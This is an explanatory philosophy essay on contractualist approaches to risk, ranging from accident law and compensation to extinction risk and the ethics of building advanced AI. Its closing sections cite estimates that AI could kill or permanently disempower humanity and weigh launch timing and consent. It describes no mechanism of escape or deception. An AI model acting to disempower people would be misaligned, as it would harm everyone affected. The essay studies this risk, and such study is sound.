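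Keating describes two stricter standards in American accident law. Under the *feasibility* standard, people must reduce a significant risk as far as they can without making the activity unviable. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 applies this standard to toxic substances at work. Under the *safety* standard, they must remove the significant risk completely, even if that means giving up the activity.

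In One Neighbour, both standards require us to spend up to nearly $10 million on moving the neighbour, as pairwise comparison does. If moving her cost more than that, the safety standard and pairwise comparison would require us to stop the activity, while the feasibility standard would let us continue it once we had done what we could afford. The feasibility standard can therefore leave people near a poor industry exposed to dangers that a rich industry would have to remove, although their lives matter just as much. But the safety standard may require shutting down an activity on which many people depend, so a contractualist has to consider what each of them would lose as well as what the neighbour would.

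Keating's standards don't follow from pairwise comparison alone. In Sole Owner, a one-in-a-million risk is probably too small to count as significant, so the stricter standards would not apply. Ordinary negligence law would apply instead, and Hand's test would require the owner to pay for the device. A strict contractualist would excuse him from paying. James notes that Keating puts his contractualist argument in terms of expected values but does not explicitly limit it to them, which may give Keating room to avoid that result.

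Keating's approach also faces a practical objection. The $9 million spent on removing a one-in-ten risk to one neighbour could prevent several deaths if we spent it on reducing small risks to many people. Keating can reply that the people who gain from endangering the neighbour owe her protection that they don't owe everyone else. This reply is persuasive when the beneficiaries would otherwise keep the money, but less persuasive when a public agency with a fixed safety budget has to choose whom to protect.

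### Is it cost-benefit analysis renamed?

Fried thinks that many contractualist principles reduce to "aggregation by a different name". In particular, she doubts that due care, once spelled out, will differ from the level of precaution that minimises total cost. She argues that every useful activity sets one person's freedom to act against another's freedom from harm, so we can regulate such activities only by accepting trade-offs between people.

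She finds an example of this in Kumar's work. Kumar lets people use what they know about themselves when they object to a principle, but he also requires their reasons to be impartially justifiable. As Fried understands this, a person who knows that a principle will kill her may appeal only to the difference it makes to an average person's chances, not to her full loss. Every complaint then becomes an average expected loss, and comparing two people's complaints gives the same answer as comparing two totals. Fried says she isn't certain how Kumar intends the requirement to work, so her reading may be too strong.

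Her charge is right about Shared Cost and about the road agency whose drivers use both junctions, but not about One Neighbour. She would accept this, since the neighbour falls under the exception she makes for people like Jeb. But she thinks such cases are rare, because we usually don't know which individuals face unusual risks, or can't act on what we know.

That may be true of the risks, but not of the costs of precautions. We usually know who will have to pay for a safety device, and it is often not the people it protects. Pairwise comparison and cost-benefit analysis should therefore quite often give different answers about how much care a firm must take. Unfortunately for contractualists, many of these cases are like Sole Owner, where pairwise comparison seems to require too little care. Contractualists can reduce the number of such cases by having firms spread the costs more evenly,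 but then the two tests give the same answer again, which is Fried's point.

Fried also accepts that contractualists could reach roughly the same conclusions as cost-benefit analysts for very different reasons, and she does not dismiss the difference. The reasons determine when officials may rely on the totals. An official who adds up costs because each citizen benefits from the practice must check whether anyone is an exception, while one who only wants the lowest total has no reason to check.

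### People harmed despite due care

Even a careful airline may injure somebody. Fried sets aside what we owe the injured person afterwards, because she thinks this is separate from whether the airline should have flown. She allows that fairness may matter a lot in deciding compensation. Theorists of tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) such as Jules Coleman and Ernest Weinrib explain compensation as corrective justice, which puts right what one person has done to another. Ex ante contractualists cannot easily use this explanation, because on their view a careful airline has not wronged Jeb.

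In Endörfer's version of the story, Jeb loses his left arm to falling debris. Ten million people live under the flight paths and gain nothing from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so we expect about ten injuries. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate someone for losing an arm. We could pay that sum to each injured person, or pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents now and owe the injured nothing more. Either way, we expect to pay $5 million.

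An ex ante contractualist can easily explain why people at risk should get something, since compensation improves their prospects at little cost to anyone else. But a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents to somebody who is neutral about risk, so on the ex ante view she can't reject $500,000 after the harm in favour of 50 cents in advance, or the reverse. She would prefer an advance payment of $1. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, lying in his field, that he has already had his dollar, and calls this the *callousness objection*.

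One reply he considers is that we have a general duty to help people who are badly hurt, whether or not anybody has wronged them. If that duty is limited to an ambulance and emergency treatment, Jeb is still without an arm or an income when we could easily have given him more. If the duty is generous enough to make up for the injury, ex post contractualists can rely on it too. Jeb would then have no strong complaint about how he ended up, so they could permit flying, and ex ante contractualists would lose one of their main advantages.

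Cai suggests that guaranteed compensation would also spare people the fear of becoming an uncompensated victim. Endörfer replies that we all live with tiny risks without being overwhelmed by fear, and that a slightly larger advance payment could make up for any fear. He says the same about people who dislike risk, since at some price, perhaps $10,000, anyone within the normal range of risk aversion would take the cash. Paying everyone that much would cost far more than compensating the injured, but he points out that contractualists are not allowed to add up the costs to different payers.

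This last reply is too quick, because there is a way of compensating the injured that everyone would prefer. Suppose a woman under the flight path has lifetime means of $600,000 and would lose $500,000 of it along with her arm. Suppose too that each doubling of her means is worth the same to her, as economists often assume. A promise of full compensation is then worth about $1.08 to her beforehand, although it costs us only 50 cents on average. Now compare two schemes:

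- We pay everyone $10,000 and the injured get nothing more.
- We pay everyone $9,999 and promise $500,000 to anyone who is injured.

The second scheme is a few cents better for everyone at risk and costs us 50 cents less for each of them. We can improve in the same way on any scheme that pays only cash in advance. So if people are averse to risk, the ex ante Pareto principle favours compensating the injured, assuming that the promise is cheap to administer and that money can make up for the injury. But this argument justifies Jeb's compensation as a sensible purchase of insurance. If everyone had been neutral about risk, it would give us no reason to prefer paying him $500,000 to having given him 50 cents in advance, even though his injury would be just as bad.

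Ex post contractualists can explain this more directly by saying that Jeb needs the money because he is the one who lost an arm. Compensation also makes their view less prohibitive. Robert Nozick defined full compensation as a payment that leaves someone no worse off than he would otherwise have been, and a person who receives it no longer has a strong complaint against flying. Endörfer concludes that ex post contractualists can permit many risky activities as long as those harmed receive enough compensation.

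Compensating people afterwards does not make everything permissible. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a six-chambered gun with five bullets in it at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once and pay for the damage. Ex ante and ex post contractualists can both reject this rule because of what it would allow people to do to one another, even with full compensation. Endörfer also thinks an ex post contractualist will tend to forbid an activity when compensation is so expensive that the people who would have to pay have the stronger complaint.

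Cai holds that a society may impose a risk only if it guarantees to compensate the victims so that the harm is "reasonably reduced". Most accounts of social insurance treat risks such as unemployment or injury as given and ask whether the state should help people cope with them, but Cai points out that societies impose many of these risks through the institutions they choose. In *Risk and justice*, Cai (2023) adds that being subject to a risk sets back a person's basic interest in autonomy. Everyone under a flight path therefore has something to object to, even if no debris ever hits them. By itself, this claim seems to favour a small payment to all of them, the scheme that Endörfer finds callous.

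Fair sharing gives a better reason for paying Jeb in particular. Passengers benefit from air travel because the society allows planes to fly over people like him, so they can hardly expect him to bear the losses alone. This reason applies even if no one was careless, so it would support a *no-fault* scheme, which pays injured people from a common fund regardless of blame. James notes that Jeremy Waldron has defended such a scheme on Rawlsian grounds. Compensating the ten people we expect debris to injure would cost passengers $5 million in all, or 50 cents each if there were ten million of them.

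## Small chances of harm to very many people

An airline can compensate the people its planes injure because most other people are unhurt and able to pay. An asteroid impact or a global nuclear war might leave nobody able to pay. These disasters also spread risk differently. Debris from planes hits people one at a time, so if planes fly over enough people, it will almost certainly hit some of them. An asteroid big enough to end humanity will almost certainly not arrive this century, but if one does, it will kill everybody together.

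### Eight billion separate risks or one shared risk

Suppose each of the world's eight billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from some cause this year. In *Separate Risks*, the cause is a rare reaction to something everybody eats, and each person's reaction is independent of everyone else's. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 7,600 and 8,400. In *Shared Risk*, the cause is an asteroid that will either miss or kill everyone. The expected number of deaths is again 8,000, although 8,000 deaths is not a possible outcome.

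Someone who minimises total expected harm treats the two cases alike, and so does an ex ante contractualist. If death counts as a harm of 100, each person has a complaint of 0.0001 in both cases. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by the chance that *somebody* suffers the harm treats them differently. In Separate Risks, whoever turns out worst off is practically certain to die, so that person's complaint is 100, as is the 7,000th worst-off person's. In Shared Risk, the worst-off person dies only if everyone does, so that person's complaint is 0.0001. The Californians in Steuwer's Gas had tiny complaints for the same reason.

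In an intermediate case, everyone belongs to a group whose members live or die together, and each group has an independent one-in-a-million chance of death.

| Number of groups | People in each group | Chance that anyone dies | Strongest complaint, ex post | Strongest complaint, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | nearly 100% | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 8,000 | 63% | 63 | 0.0001 |
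| 1,000 | 8 million | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 8 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in every row. The ex post view becomes more lenient as people's fates become more closely linked, even though nobody becomes safer. These figures are illustrative, but the philosopher Emma Curran has published a smaller case with the same pattern.

Suppose everyone can take a pill that prevents a headache, which scores 0.1, and each batch has a one-in-a-million chance of being lethal. If the manufacturer makes a separate batch for each person, about 8,000 people will die, so an ex post contractualist forbids the pill. If the manufacturer makes one batch for everybody, the strongest complaint against the pill drops to 0.0001, and she permits it. Switching to one batch saves no lives on average and creates a chance of human extinction, which few people would call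 an improvement. An ex ante contractualist permits the pill in both cases, because it is a good gamble for each person.

### New Yorkers against Texans

Francis built his theory around a case of shared risk that he calls *Deaths vs Risks of Death*. There is a one in ten thousand chance that a disaster will kill all eight million people in New York, and a hundred Texans are sure to die unless we help them. We know all of these people by name. We can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. Removing the risk saves 800 people on average, while helping the Texans saves 100.

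Each New Yorker has a complaint of 0.01 and each Texan has one of 100, so on the ex ante view we should save the Texans. Most ex post contractualists would agree, because there is only a small chance that anyone in New York will die. Francis thinks we should protect the New Yorkers. He starts from the lottery that will pick 800 of them to die, and takes it as obvious that we should save those 800 rather than Ted, the one Californian. If so, a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death must have some weight against certain death. By his Individualist Restriction, a New Yorker's claim must then still count if she faces the risk alone, or if all eight million New Yorkers face it from a single disaster. If the New Yorkers' claims count, they add up to 80,000, against 10,000 for the Texans.

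Francis also makes an argument about respect. On a common view, we should ignore a weak claim only if appealing to it would be disrespectful to someone with a much stronger one. It would be disrespectful to tell a Texan that we are letting him die to prevent headaches, but Francis doesn't think it would be disrespectful to tell him that we are protecting eight million people from a small risk of death.

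Steuwer, who is prepared to save Ted, can reject this argument at the start. Others may worry about its more extreme implications. Suppose there were a one-in-a-trillion chance of a disaster that would kill a quadrillion people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so on Francis's theory we should apparently eliminate this chance rather than save a hundred people who are otherwise certain to die. Philosophers call this sort of result *fanaticism*, because a large enough benefit can make almost any chance of achieving it worth pursuing, however small.

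### Curran on the claims of future people

The figure of a quadrillion comes from the debate over *longtermism*, the view that we can do the most good by improving the prospects of people in the very distant future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think we should expect at least 100 trillion people to live after us, and that a quadrillion is a more reasonable estimate. If they are right, slightly reducing the chance of extinction would do more good in total than almost anything we could do for people alive now. Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that people who reject adding up small claims cannot rely on this reasoning, whether they judge risks ex ante or ex post.

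In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save the lives of ten patients. With the same money, he could fund research into a danger (from artificial intelligence, in her version) that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all hundred million people in a country. The research would halve that chance, saving 50 people on average, 40 more than the treatment.

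Ex ante, each patient has a complaint of 100 and each inhabitant has one of 0.00005, so under pairwise comparison Arthur must treat the patients. Limited aggregation could help the inhabitants only if their claims are relevant. Curran argues that they aren't, using a *Sacrifice Test* that she bases on Voorhoeve's appeal to duties of rescue. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. He would be wrong not to cross, even though there is a very small risk that a car will kill him. So Curran thinks that a tiny risk of death, like a headache, doesn't count against a large risk of death.

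The comparison with headaches may not hold for large numbers. Suppose a million people could save the child only if each of them took a one-in-ten-thousand risk of being run over. About a hundred would die, and few of us would say that they all had to cross. But opponents of aggregation think a million people should put up with headaches to save one child. The example has less force if the million would all live or die together, which is the kind of risk Arthur faces.

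An ex post contractualist seems able to justify choosing the research, since fifty deaths are worse than ten. Curran replies that there is no possible outcome in which fifty people die. Either the catastrophe happens and kills a hundred million people, or it kills nobody. Her method is easier to follow in a smaller case from *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022). Bernard will almost certainly die unless he gets five doses of a medicine, and the same five doses could vaccinate five other people. If exactly one of the five is sure to fall ill, that person has a complaint of 100, as strong as Bernard's. If there is only a 60% chance of this, the complaint is 60. If each of them has an independent one-in-five chance of falling ill, the strongest complaint is about 67, the next is about 26 and the third is about 6. If we add a version in which there is a one-in-five chance that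 all five fall ill together, each has a complaint of only 20, although the expected number of deaths is still one.

In the same way, each of the hundred million inhabitants has an ex post complaint of only 0.00005, and Arthur should treat the patients. The result changes if the inhabitants' risks are independent. About a hundred of them will then die without the research and about fifty with it. The person ranked 75th from the bottom will almost certainly die in the first case and survive in the second, and so has a complaint of about 99. Curran accepts that Arthur should then fund the research.

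Curran defends treating the two versions differently because Arthur can say different things to the patients in each. If the risks are independent, he can tell them that he let them die to save about fifty other people, but if the risk is shared, he has to admit that he almost certainly saved no one. In her view, expected numbers matter only because they usually indicate what will happen.

This is natural to say about a single choice but harder to accept about many. Suppose two million philanthropists each face Arthur's choice, each with a different catastrophe at stake. If they all treat the patients, they will save 20 million people, but on average one catastrophe they could have prevented will kill 100 million. Each could truthfully say that the research would almost certainly have saved nobody.

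In a comment on an online *Summary* of Curran's argument, the philosopher Richard Chappell asked why people should have an ex post complaint about a risk if the harm never happens. Either a hundred million people die or none do, so it seems that people should have full complaints or none. Another commenter replied that we have to decide what to do before we know the outcome, and that we can't count every possible death at full strength, because we would then have to leave a terrible migraine untreated if treatment had a one-in-100-billion chance of killing a bystander.

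Curran considers a compromise in which we decide which claims are relevant before we discount them. The inhabitants' claims against death would then count, and together they would outweigh the patients' claims. She objects that this would forbid a flight path over an island with one inhabitant, because his undiscounted claim against death would exclude every passenger's claim to a shorter journey. But this objection does not affect Francis's theory. On that theory, the islander's tiny claim can't exclude the passengers' claims, and the inhabitants' claims still count against the patients'.

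Another objection is that real risks of extinction may be much higher than one in a million. Curran replies that the strength of a complaint depends on how much we can reduce a risk, and that we have little control over the distant future. She makes an exception for measures that are likely to work, such as leaving money in trust. She also allows that people who can expect to be very badly off may have stronger claims to even small improvements.

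She doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism. She thinks a plausible theory should require us to stop a train to save a man on the track, however many passengers that delays, and should also permit us to work on preventing catastrophes. She suspects that no theory can consistently do both. Her argument seems to apply to ordinary precautions against rare natural disasters too, so some readers may reject the theories instead.

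### Malaria nets or protection from extinction

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, applies the ex ante view to charitable giving. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets. The argument starts from Scanlon's verdict about Jones, that we should prevent a grave harm to one person rather than tiny harms to many, and extends it to probabilities. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's. Removing the others' risks would save two people on average, compared with half a person for removing Amy's. But Amy's complaint is 50 times as strong as anyone else's, so we should probably protect her. Similarly, a donation for nets reduces some children's risk of death much more than a donation to prevent extinction reduces anyone's,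 so the ex ante contractualist should buy nets.

Fischer and his collaborator consider the reply that some extinction risks are far larger than the risk from asteroids. Apart from AI, the highest estimate they cite for a danger created by people is one in thirty, from the philosopher Toby Ord. They answer that prevention might lower a risk by one *basis point*, or one in ten thousand, and that multiplying these figures gives a very small probability. But a cut of one basis point normally means that the risk falls by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 3.33% to 3.32%, so the figures should not be multiplied. Each living person's chance of survival would rise by one in ten thousand. If a net improves a child's chances by one in a thousand, the child's complaint is only ten times as strong as each of theirs, and limited aggregation might allow the weaker complaints to count. Fischer and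 his collaborator concede that a big enough reduction in a big enough risk to living people would reverse their conclusion.

The conclusion could also change if the danger were much worse than death. Suppose we can cut one person's chance of being tortured for fifty years and then killed from 0.0002 to 0.0001, or another person's chance of dying now from 0.2 to 0.1. The person facing torture has the stronger complaint if that fate is more than a thousand times as bad as death. Fischer and his collaborator think this is possible in principle but expect such risks to be extremely unlikely. They also doubt that anyone could justify leaving a child to catch malaria by citing a tiny change in a remote risk.

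### People who may never exist

So far we have assumed that future people can make claims just as living people can, but Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem* casts doubt on this. Our choices affect which people are born. Someone who suffers because of a policy might never have existed without it, so it is hard to say that the policy made her worse off. Curran sets this problem aside because she wants to show that the claims of future people are usually weak even if the problem has a solution.

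Rethink Priorities gives another reason why a possible person's complaint is weak. A man may produce two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman may have 350,000 eggs, so even if we knew that a couple would have one child, the chance of its being any particular possible child would be about one in 700 quadrillion. If an ex ante contractualist discounts a possible person's complaint by the chance that the person will exist, the complaint has almost no weight.

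This way of discounting has an unacceptable implication. Suppose we bury nuclear waste carelessly, and it is certain to poison a thousand people five hundred years from now. Nobody we could pick out today has more than a minute chance of being one of them, so the ex ante contractualist would have to say that no one has a serious complaint.

We could avoid this by saying that we owe justification to future people *whoever they turn out to be*, an idea that Fischer and his collaborator trace to Caspar Hare. They reject it because contractualism is supposed to explain why we care about morality, and most people don't care about justifying themselves to people in the far future. This isn't a strong reason, because many people care just as little about justifying themselves to strangers with malaria, and contractualists don't conclude that those strangers have no claims.

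Hare's idea helps with the nuclear waste, because people will exist whom it could poison, but it helps less with extinction. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later never exist, so none of them can object, and if humanity survives, they have lost nothing. This resembles Zameska's point that a standpoint matters only if it represents a real person. Contractualists can still think it would be terrible if there were no future generations, but they may have to treat that loss as Scanlon treats the flooding of the Grand Canyon, as a serious matter that falls outside what we owe to one another.

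### What living people would gain

Human extinction would kill people alive today, so they have a complaint against it whether or not the unborn do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that living people's interests alone justify much more spending on prevention. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together carry at least a 17% risk of one over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

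Shulman and Thornley list measures that the American government could take, such as developing prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
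2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement, not a measurement. If we count only living Americans and keep the other cautious assumptions, the programme is worthwhile only if the reduction is at least about 0.08 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

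This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up different people's gains. But the argument can work without adding them up, because the case has the same structure as Shared Cost, where every customer paid for a safety device and every customer was safer. If the cost were split equally, each living American would pay about $1,200 for protection worth about $1,570 on average. Some people would gain less, such as the very old or those too poor to spend much on safety. The government could allow for this by charging people in proportion to their benefit. Each taxpayer would then pay about 77 cents for every dollar of protection, and nobody could object that the programme was a bad bargain for them.

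An ex post contractualist can accept the programme too, even though people's fates are linked. Anyone who would die in the catastrophe has a complaint against death, reduced to a thousandth of its full strength. On the same assumptions about money and delay, the reduced complaint is worth about $3,600, still more than the programme costs any one taxpayer.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not act as if the loss of future generations would outweigh everything else. In principle, such a policy could require paying researchers to abandon slightly risky work, or building sealed underground colonies, while cutting pensions and medical care. They object that democratic voters would never accept this. Contractualists can add that living people would have strong complaints against these burdens, and that the people who would benefit most might never exist.

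The argument is less successful if the $400 billion could instead treat patients who are certain to die without it. Each patient has a complaint of 100, while each American has a complaint of 0.055 against going without the programme. Under pairwise comparison, we should treat the patients even if the programme would save more people on average. Francis, crediting Otsuka, mentions the possible reply that a social policy of saving the greater expected number might be in each person's interest beforehand. But this reply relies on people's prospects before they know who will be ill, and Frick's decomposition test rules out such appeals once the patients are ill.

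The result also depends on how much money we consider at once. Suppose $5,000 buys a thousand nets, each of which cuts one child's risk of death by one in a thousand. Another $5,000 protects another thousand children, but it doesn't give any one child a stronger complaint. Spending on a shared danger is different, because every extra dollar reduces the same risk for everyone. If the benefits are proportional to spending, $5,000 of the programme lowers each American's risk by about seven in a trillion, so a child who needs a net has a far stronger complaint. The full $400 billion lowers each American's risk by 5.5 in ten thousand, more than half as much as a net does for a child. A contractualist who compares the options $5,000 at a time will therefore always buy nets, but one who compares whole budgets may find the two sets of complaints similar in strength.

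## Catastrophic risk from advanced AI

Curran and Rethink Priorities ask how a donor should respond to dangers that other people create. A company that builds advanced AI creates the danger, and it may also greatly benefit the people it endangers. Contractualists have written very little about whether such a company may go ahead. Their work on catastrophe is mostly about how to spend money on prevention, and recent papers on contractualism and AI are mostly about how machines should reason. The person-by-person verdicts here are therefore applications of the theory, and its defenders might dispute them.

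### How large the risk might be

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so every estimate of the risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley collect several. Toby Ord gives a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century. He multiplies the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 (50%) by the chance of such a catastrophe if it does (20%). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith puts the risk above 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently and severely disempower humanity. Shulman and Thornley admit that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on the answers to an earlier survey.

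Other writers think the danger is much greater. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. Bostrom (2026) says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain.

These estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Some include outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, and Ord's 20% applies only if human-level AI is built. An ex ante contractualist needs to know what would happen to each person and how likely it is, and the published estimates rarely include this information.

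### Bostrom's gamble on a longer life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be good for people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares a launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

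A contractualist considers each person rather than the average, but on these figures that makes little difference. A baby with 80 years ahead of her has more to lose than almost anyone, yet even with a 90% risk that a launch kills everybody, her life expectancy after it would be 0.1 × 1,400 = 140 years. Everyone else's life expectancy would rise too, so if expected years are what matter, the ex ante Pareto principle favours a launch that will probably kill everybody. Appealing to the separateness of persons doesn't help, because nobody loses expected years for the sake of anybody else.

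One objection is that a person's thousandth year is worth less to her than her fortieth. Bostrom agrees that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so he also considers a formula on which the value of *L* more years of life is proportional to *L* to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ means more caution. He takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics. Without his other adjustments, this lowers the cut-off only from 97% to about 93%.

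But someone with that γ would also accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double her remaining years, which seems reckless. Someone who would accept at most a 7% risk has a γ of about 0.9, and her cut-off is about 30%. If the most cautious reasonable person sets the limit, as with the parents choosing a vaccine, it could be far below 30%.

Bostrom says that his models don't imply any particular policy on their own. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

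### Growth for some and danger for everyone

The economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against higher incomes. In the model he presented at Markus Academy (2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption and adds to the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption. Jones (2024) uses this approach in *The AI Dilemma* to ask when rapid progress should continue and when it should stop.

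Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Let life at today's income have a utility of 6, and let utility rise with the logarithm of consumption. If a planner uses the AI for *T* years and then stops, expected utility is e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*), which is highest when *T* is 40. People would then be about 55 times as rich if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that utility is 7 − 1/*c* at *c* times today's consumption, the planner stops after about four and a half years and accepts a risk of about 4%.

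The planner treats everyone as having the same income. Suppose instead that one farmer, like Jeb under the flight path, would gain nothing from the growth. With logarithmic utility, 40 years of AI raises everyone else's expected utility from 6 to 6.7 and lowers his from 6 to 4. He loses almost three times as much as anyone else gains, so on the ex ante view he can reject the plan even if he is the only person in this position. Flying was different because Jeb's risk was only one in a million. The planner could answer the farmer's complaint by giving him a share of the income, but not by citing the number of other people who would be rich.

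### Nora and Walter

When AI offers smaller benefits, people's interests conflict more sharply. Suppose that AI built now will kill everyone with probability 0.2 and otherwise add ten years to everyone's life. Without it, Nora, who is 30, has 50 years left, and Walter, who is 80, has 9.

- Nora's expected remaining life becomes 0.8 × 60 = 48 years, so she loses 2.
- Walter's becomes 0.8 × 19 = 15.2 years, so he gains 6.2.

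If the choice affected only these two, an ex ante contractualist would build the AI, because Walter's complaint against going without it is three times as strong as Nora's complaint against having it. The verdict would be the same if there were nine people like Nora for each person like Walter. Someone who added up the years would reach the opposite verdict, since the nine would lose 18 years in total and Walter would gain 6.2.

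The ex ante verdict changes when we include children. A newborn girl with a life expectancy of 85 years would have an expected 0.8 × 95 = 76 years if the AI were built, so she loses 9. The most anyone can gain is 8 years, for a patient who is about to die. The girl therefore has the strongest complaint, and the company may not build. Under pairwise comparison, the verdict depends only on the longest and shortest life expectancies in the world, and the billions of people in between make no difference. If the longest life expectancy were 75 years, the company would have to build.

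Ex post contractualism sides with Nora, even without the newborn. If the AI kills everyone, she loses 50 years, and discounting this by the 20% chance gives her a complaint of 10. If the company holds back, each person loses an 80% chance of ten more years, a complaint of 8. On the ex ante view, Nora's chance of ten extra years offsets most of her complaint about dying, but on the ex post view it does not, because she never gets those years in the outcome where she dies.

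### If waiting makes AI safer

Suppose that, besides building now or never, the company could wait five years and halve the risk to 0.1. Nora would then live five more years for certain and could expect 0.9 × 55 after that, for a total of 54.5 years, compared with 48 if the company builds now. Walter could expect 5 + 0.9 × 14 = 17.6 years, compared with 15.2. Both should want the company to wait.

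Waiting is worse for people who will die during the wait. A patient with a few days to live would give up a gain of about 8 years. The newborn's complaint against building now is larger, at 10 years, because waiting would give her an expected 86 years instead of 76. On the ex ante view, the company must therefore wait, although about 310 million people would die in five years at the current rate.

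Bostrom also finds that delay is often worthwhile, but usually only for a few years. In his models, very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour launching early, because the risk either falls quickly or hardly falls at all. He thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

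Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so he argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would shorten the best delay. A contractualist could reply that Walter has already had 80 years, while Nora would have had only 30 if the AI killed her. Bostrom considers a similar view, that living much beyond about seventy adds little to how well off a person is, and agrees that it would favour waiting longer. He rejects it partly because very old people usually want to go on living. In one study, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year of life they would trade for excellent health, and over two-thirds would part with a month at most.

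### Endangering people without their consent

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon may not operate on somebody who refuses, however good the odds. Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump the car over an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone inside. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström says the companies have asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

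He asks for collective consent, rather than the consent of every individual, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, he argues that no large project could ever go ahead if each person had a veto, and that anything less than a veto is not really informed consent.

Contractualism differs from both proposals because it gives a veto only to people who could *reasonably* reject the principle, and it does not count votes. If people like Nora outnumber people like Walter by nine to one, and everyone votes for the option that gives them the longer life expectancy, the AI loses. Pairwise comparison, however, favors Walter. A contractualist who accepts the result of an election must therefore explain why the number of voters should matter. One explanation is that a fair vote gives everyone an equal say over a danger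 that nobody can escape. Scanlon's officials could warn residents to stay away from the hazardous waste, but a warning could not help anyone avoid a superintelligence.

Building would also impose a danger on Nora, whereas holding back would only withhold a benefit from Walter. Suppose an imposed loss counts for twice as much as a withheld gain. Nora's complaint against building rises from 2 to 2 × 10 − 8 = 12, and Walter's complaint against holding back falls from 6.2 to 8 − 2 × 1.8 = 4.4. Nora's complaint is the stronger one once imposed losses count for more than about 1.4 times as much as withheld gains. This seems a modest weight, since most people think killing someone is much worse than letting someone die.

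Walter has a better reply if a government is deciding whether to ban the AI. A ban would stop a company willing to help him, which is harder to describe as merely withholding a benefit. But the company can help Walter only by endangering Nora, and people don't usually have a right to a rescue that endangers a stranger.

### Whose estimate counts

All these results depend on a 20% risk. The table shows how many years each person can expect to gain or lose if the company builds now rather than never.

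| Chance that everyone dies | Newborn (85 years left) | Nora (50 left) | Walter (9 left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5.25 | +7 | +9.05 |
| 10% | +0.5 | +4 | +8.1 |
| 20% | −9 | −2 | +6.2 |
| 50% | −37.5 | −20 | +0.5 |

If the chance of extinction is 5% or 10%, everyone's prospects improve, and the ex ante Pareto principle implies that the company should build the AI. Many people would be appalled by a 10% chance of human extinction in return for ten more years of life each. One reason may be the loss of all future generations, which the principle doesn't count. At 20%, the newborn can reject the plan, and at 50%, Walter gains almost nothing. So informed people can reach opposite verdicts just because they disagree about the probability.

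An ex ante contractualist could average the estimates, but then the newborn has to bear a risk based on an estimate that many experts consider much too low. If the most pessimistic reasonable estimate is used instead, one person with good credentials could block almost any new technology. Relying on the company's own estimate is worse, because of the *winner's curse* that Shulman and Thornley describe. Other things being equal, the company most likely to go ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger.

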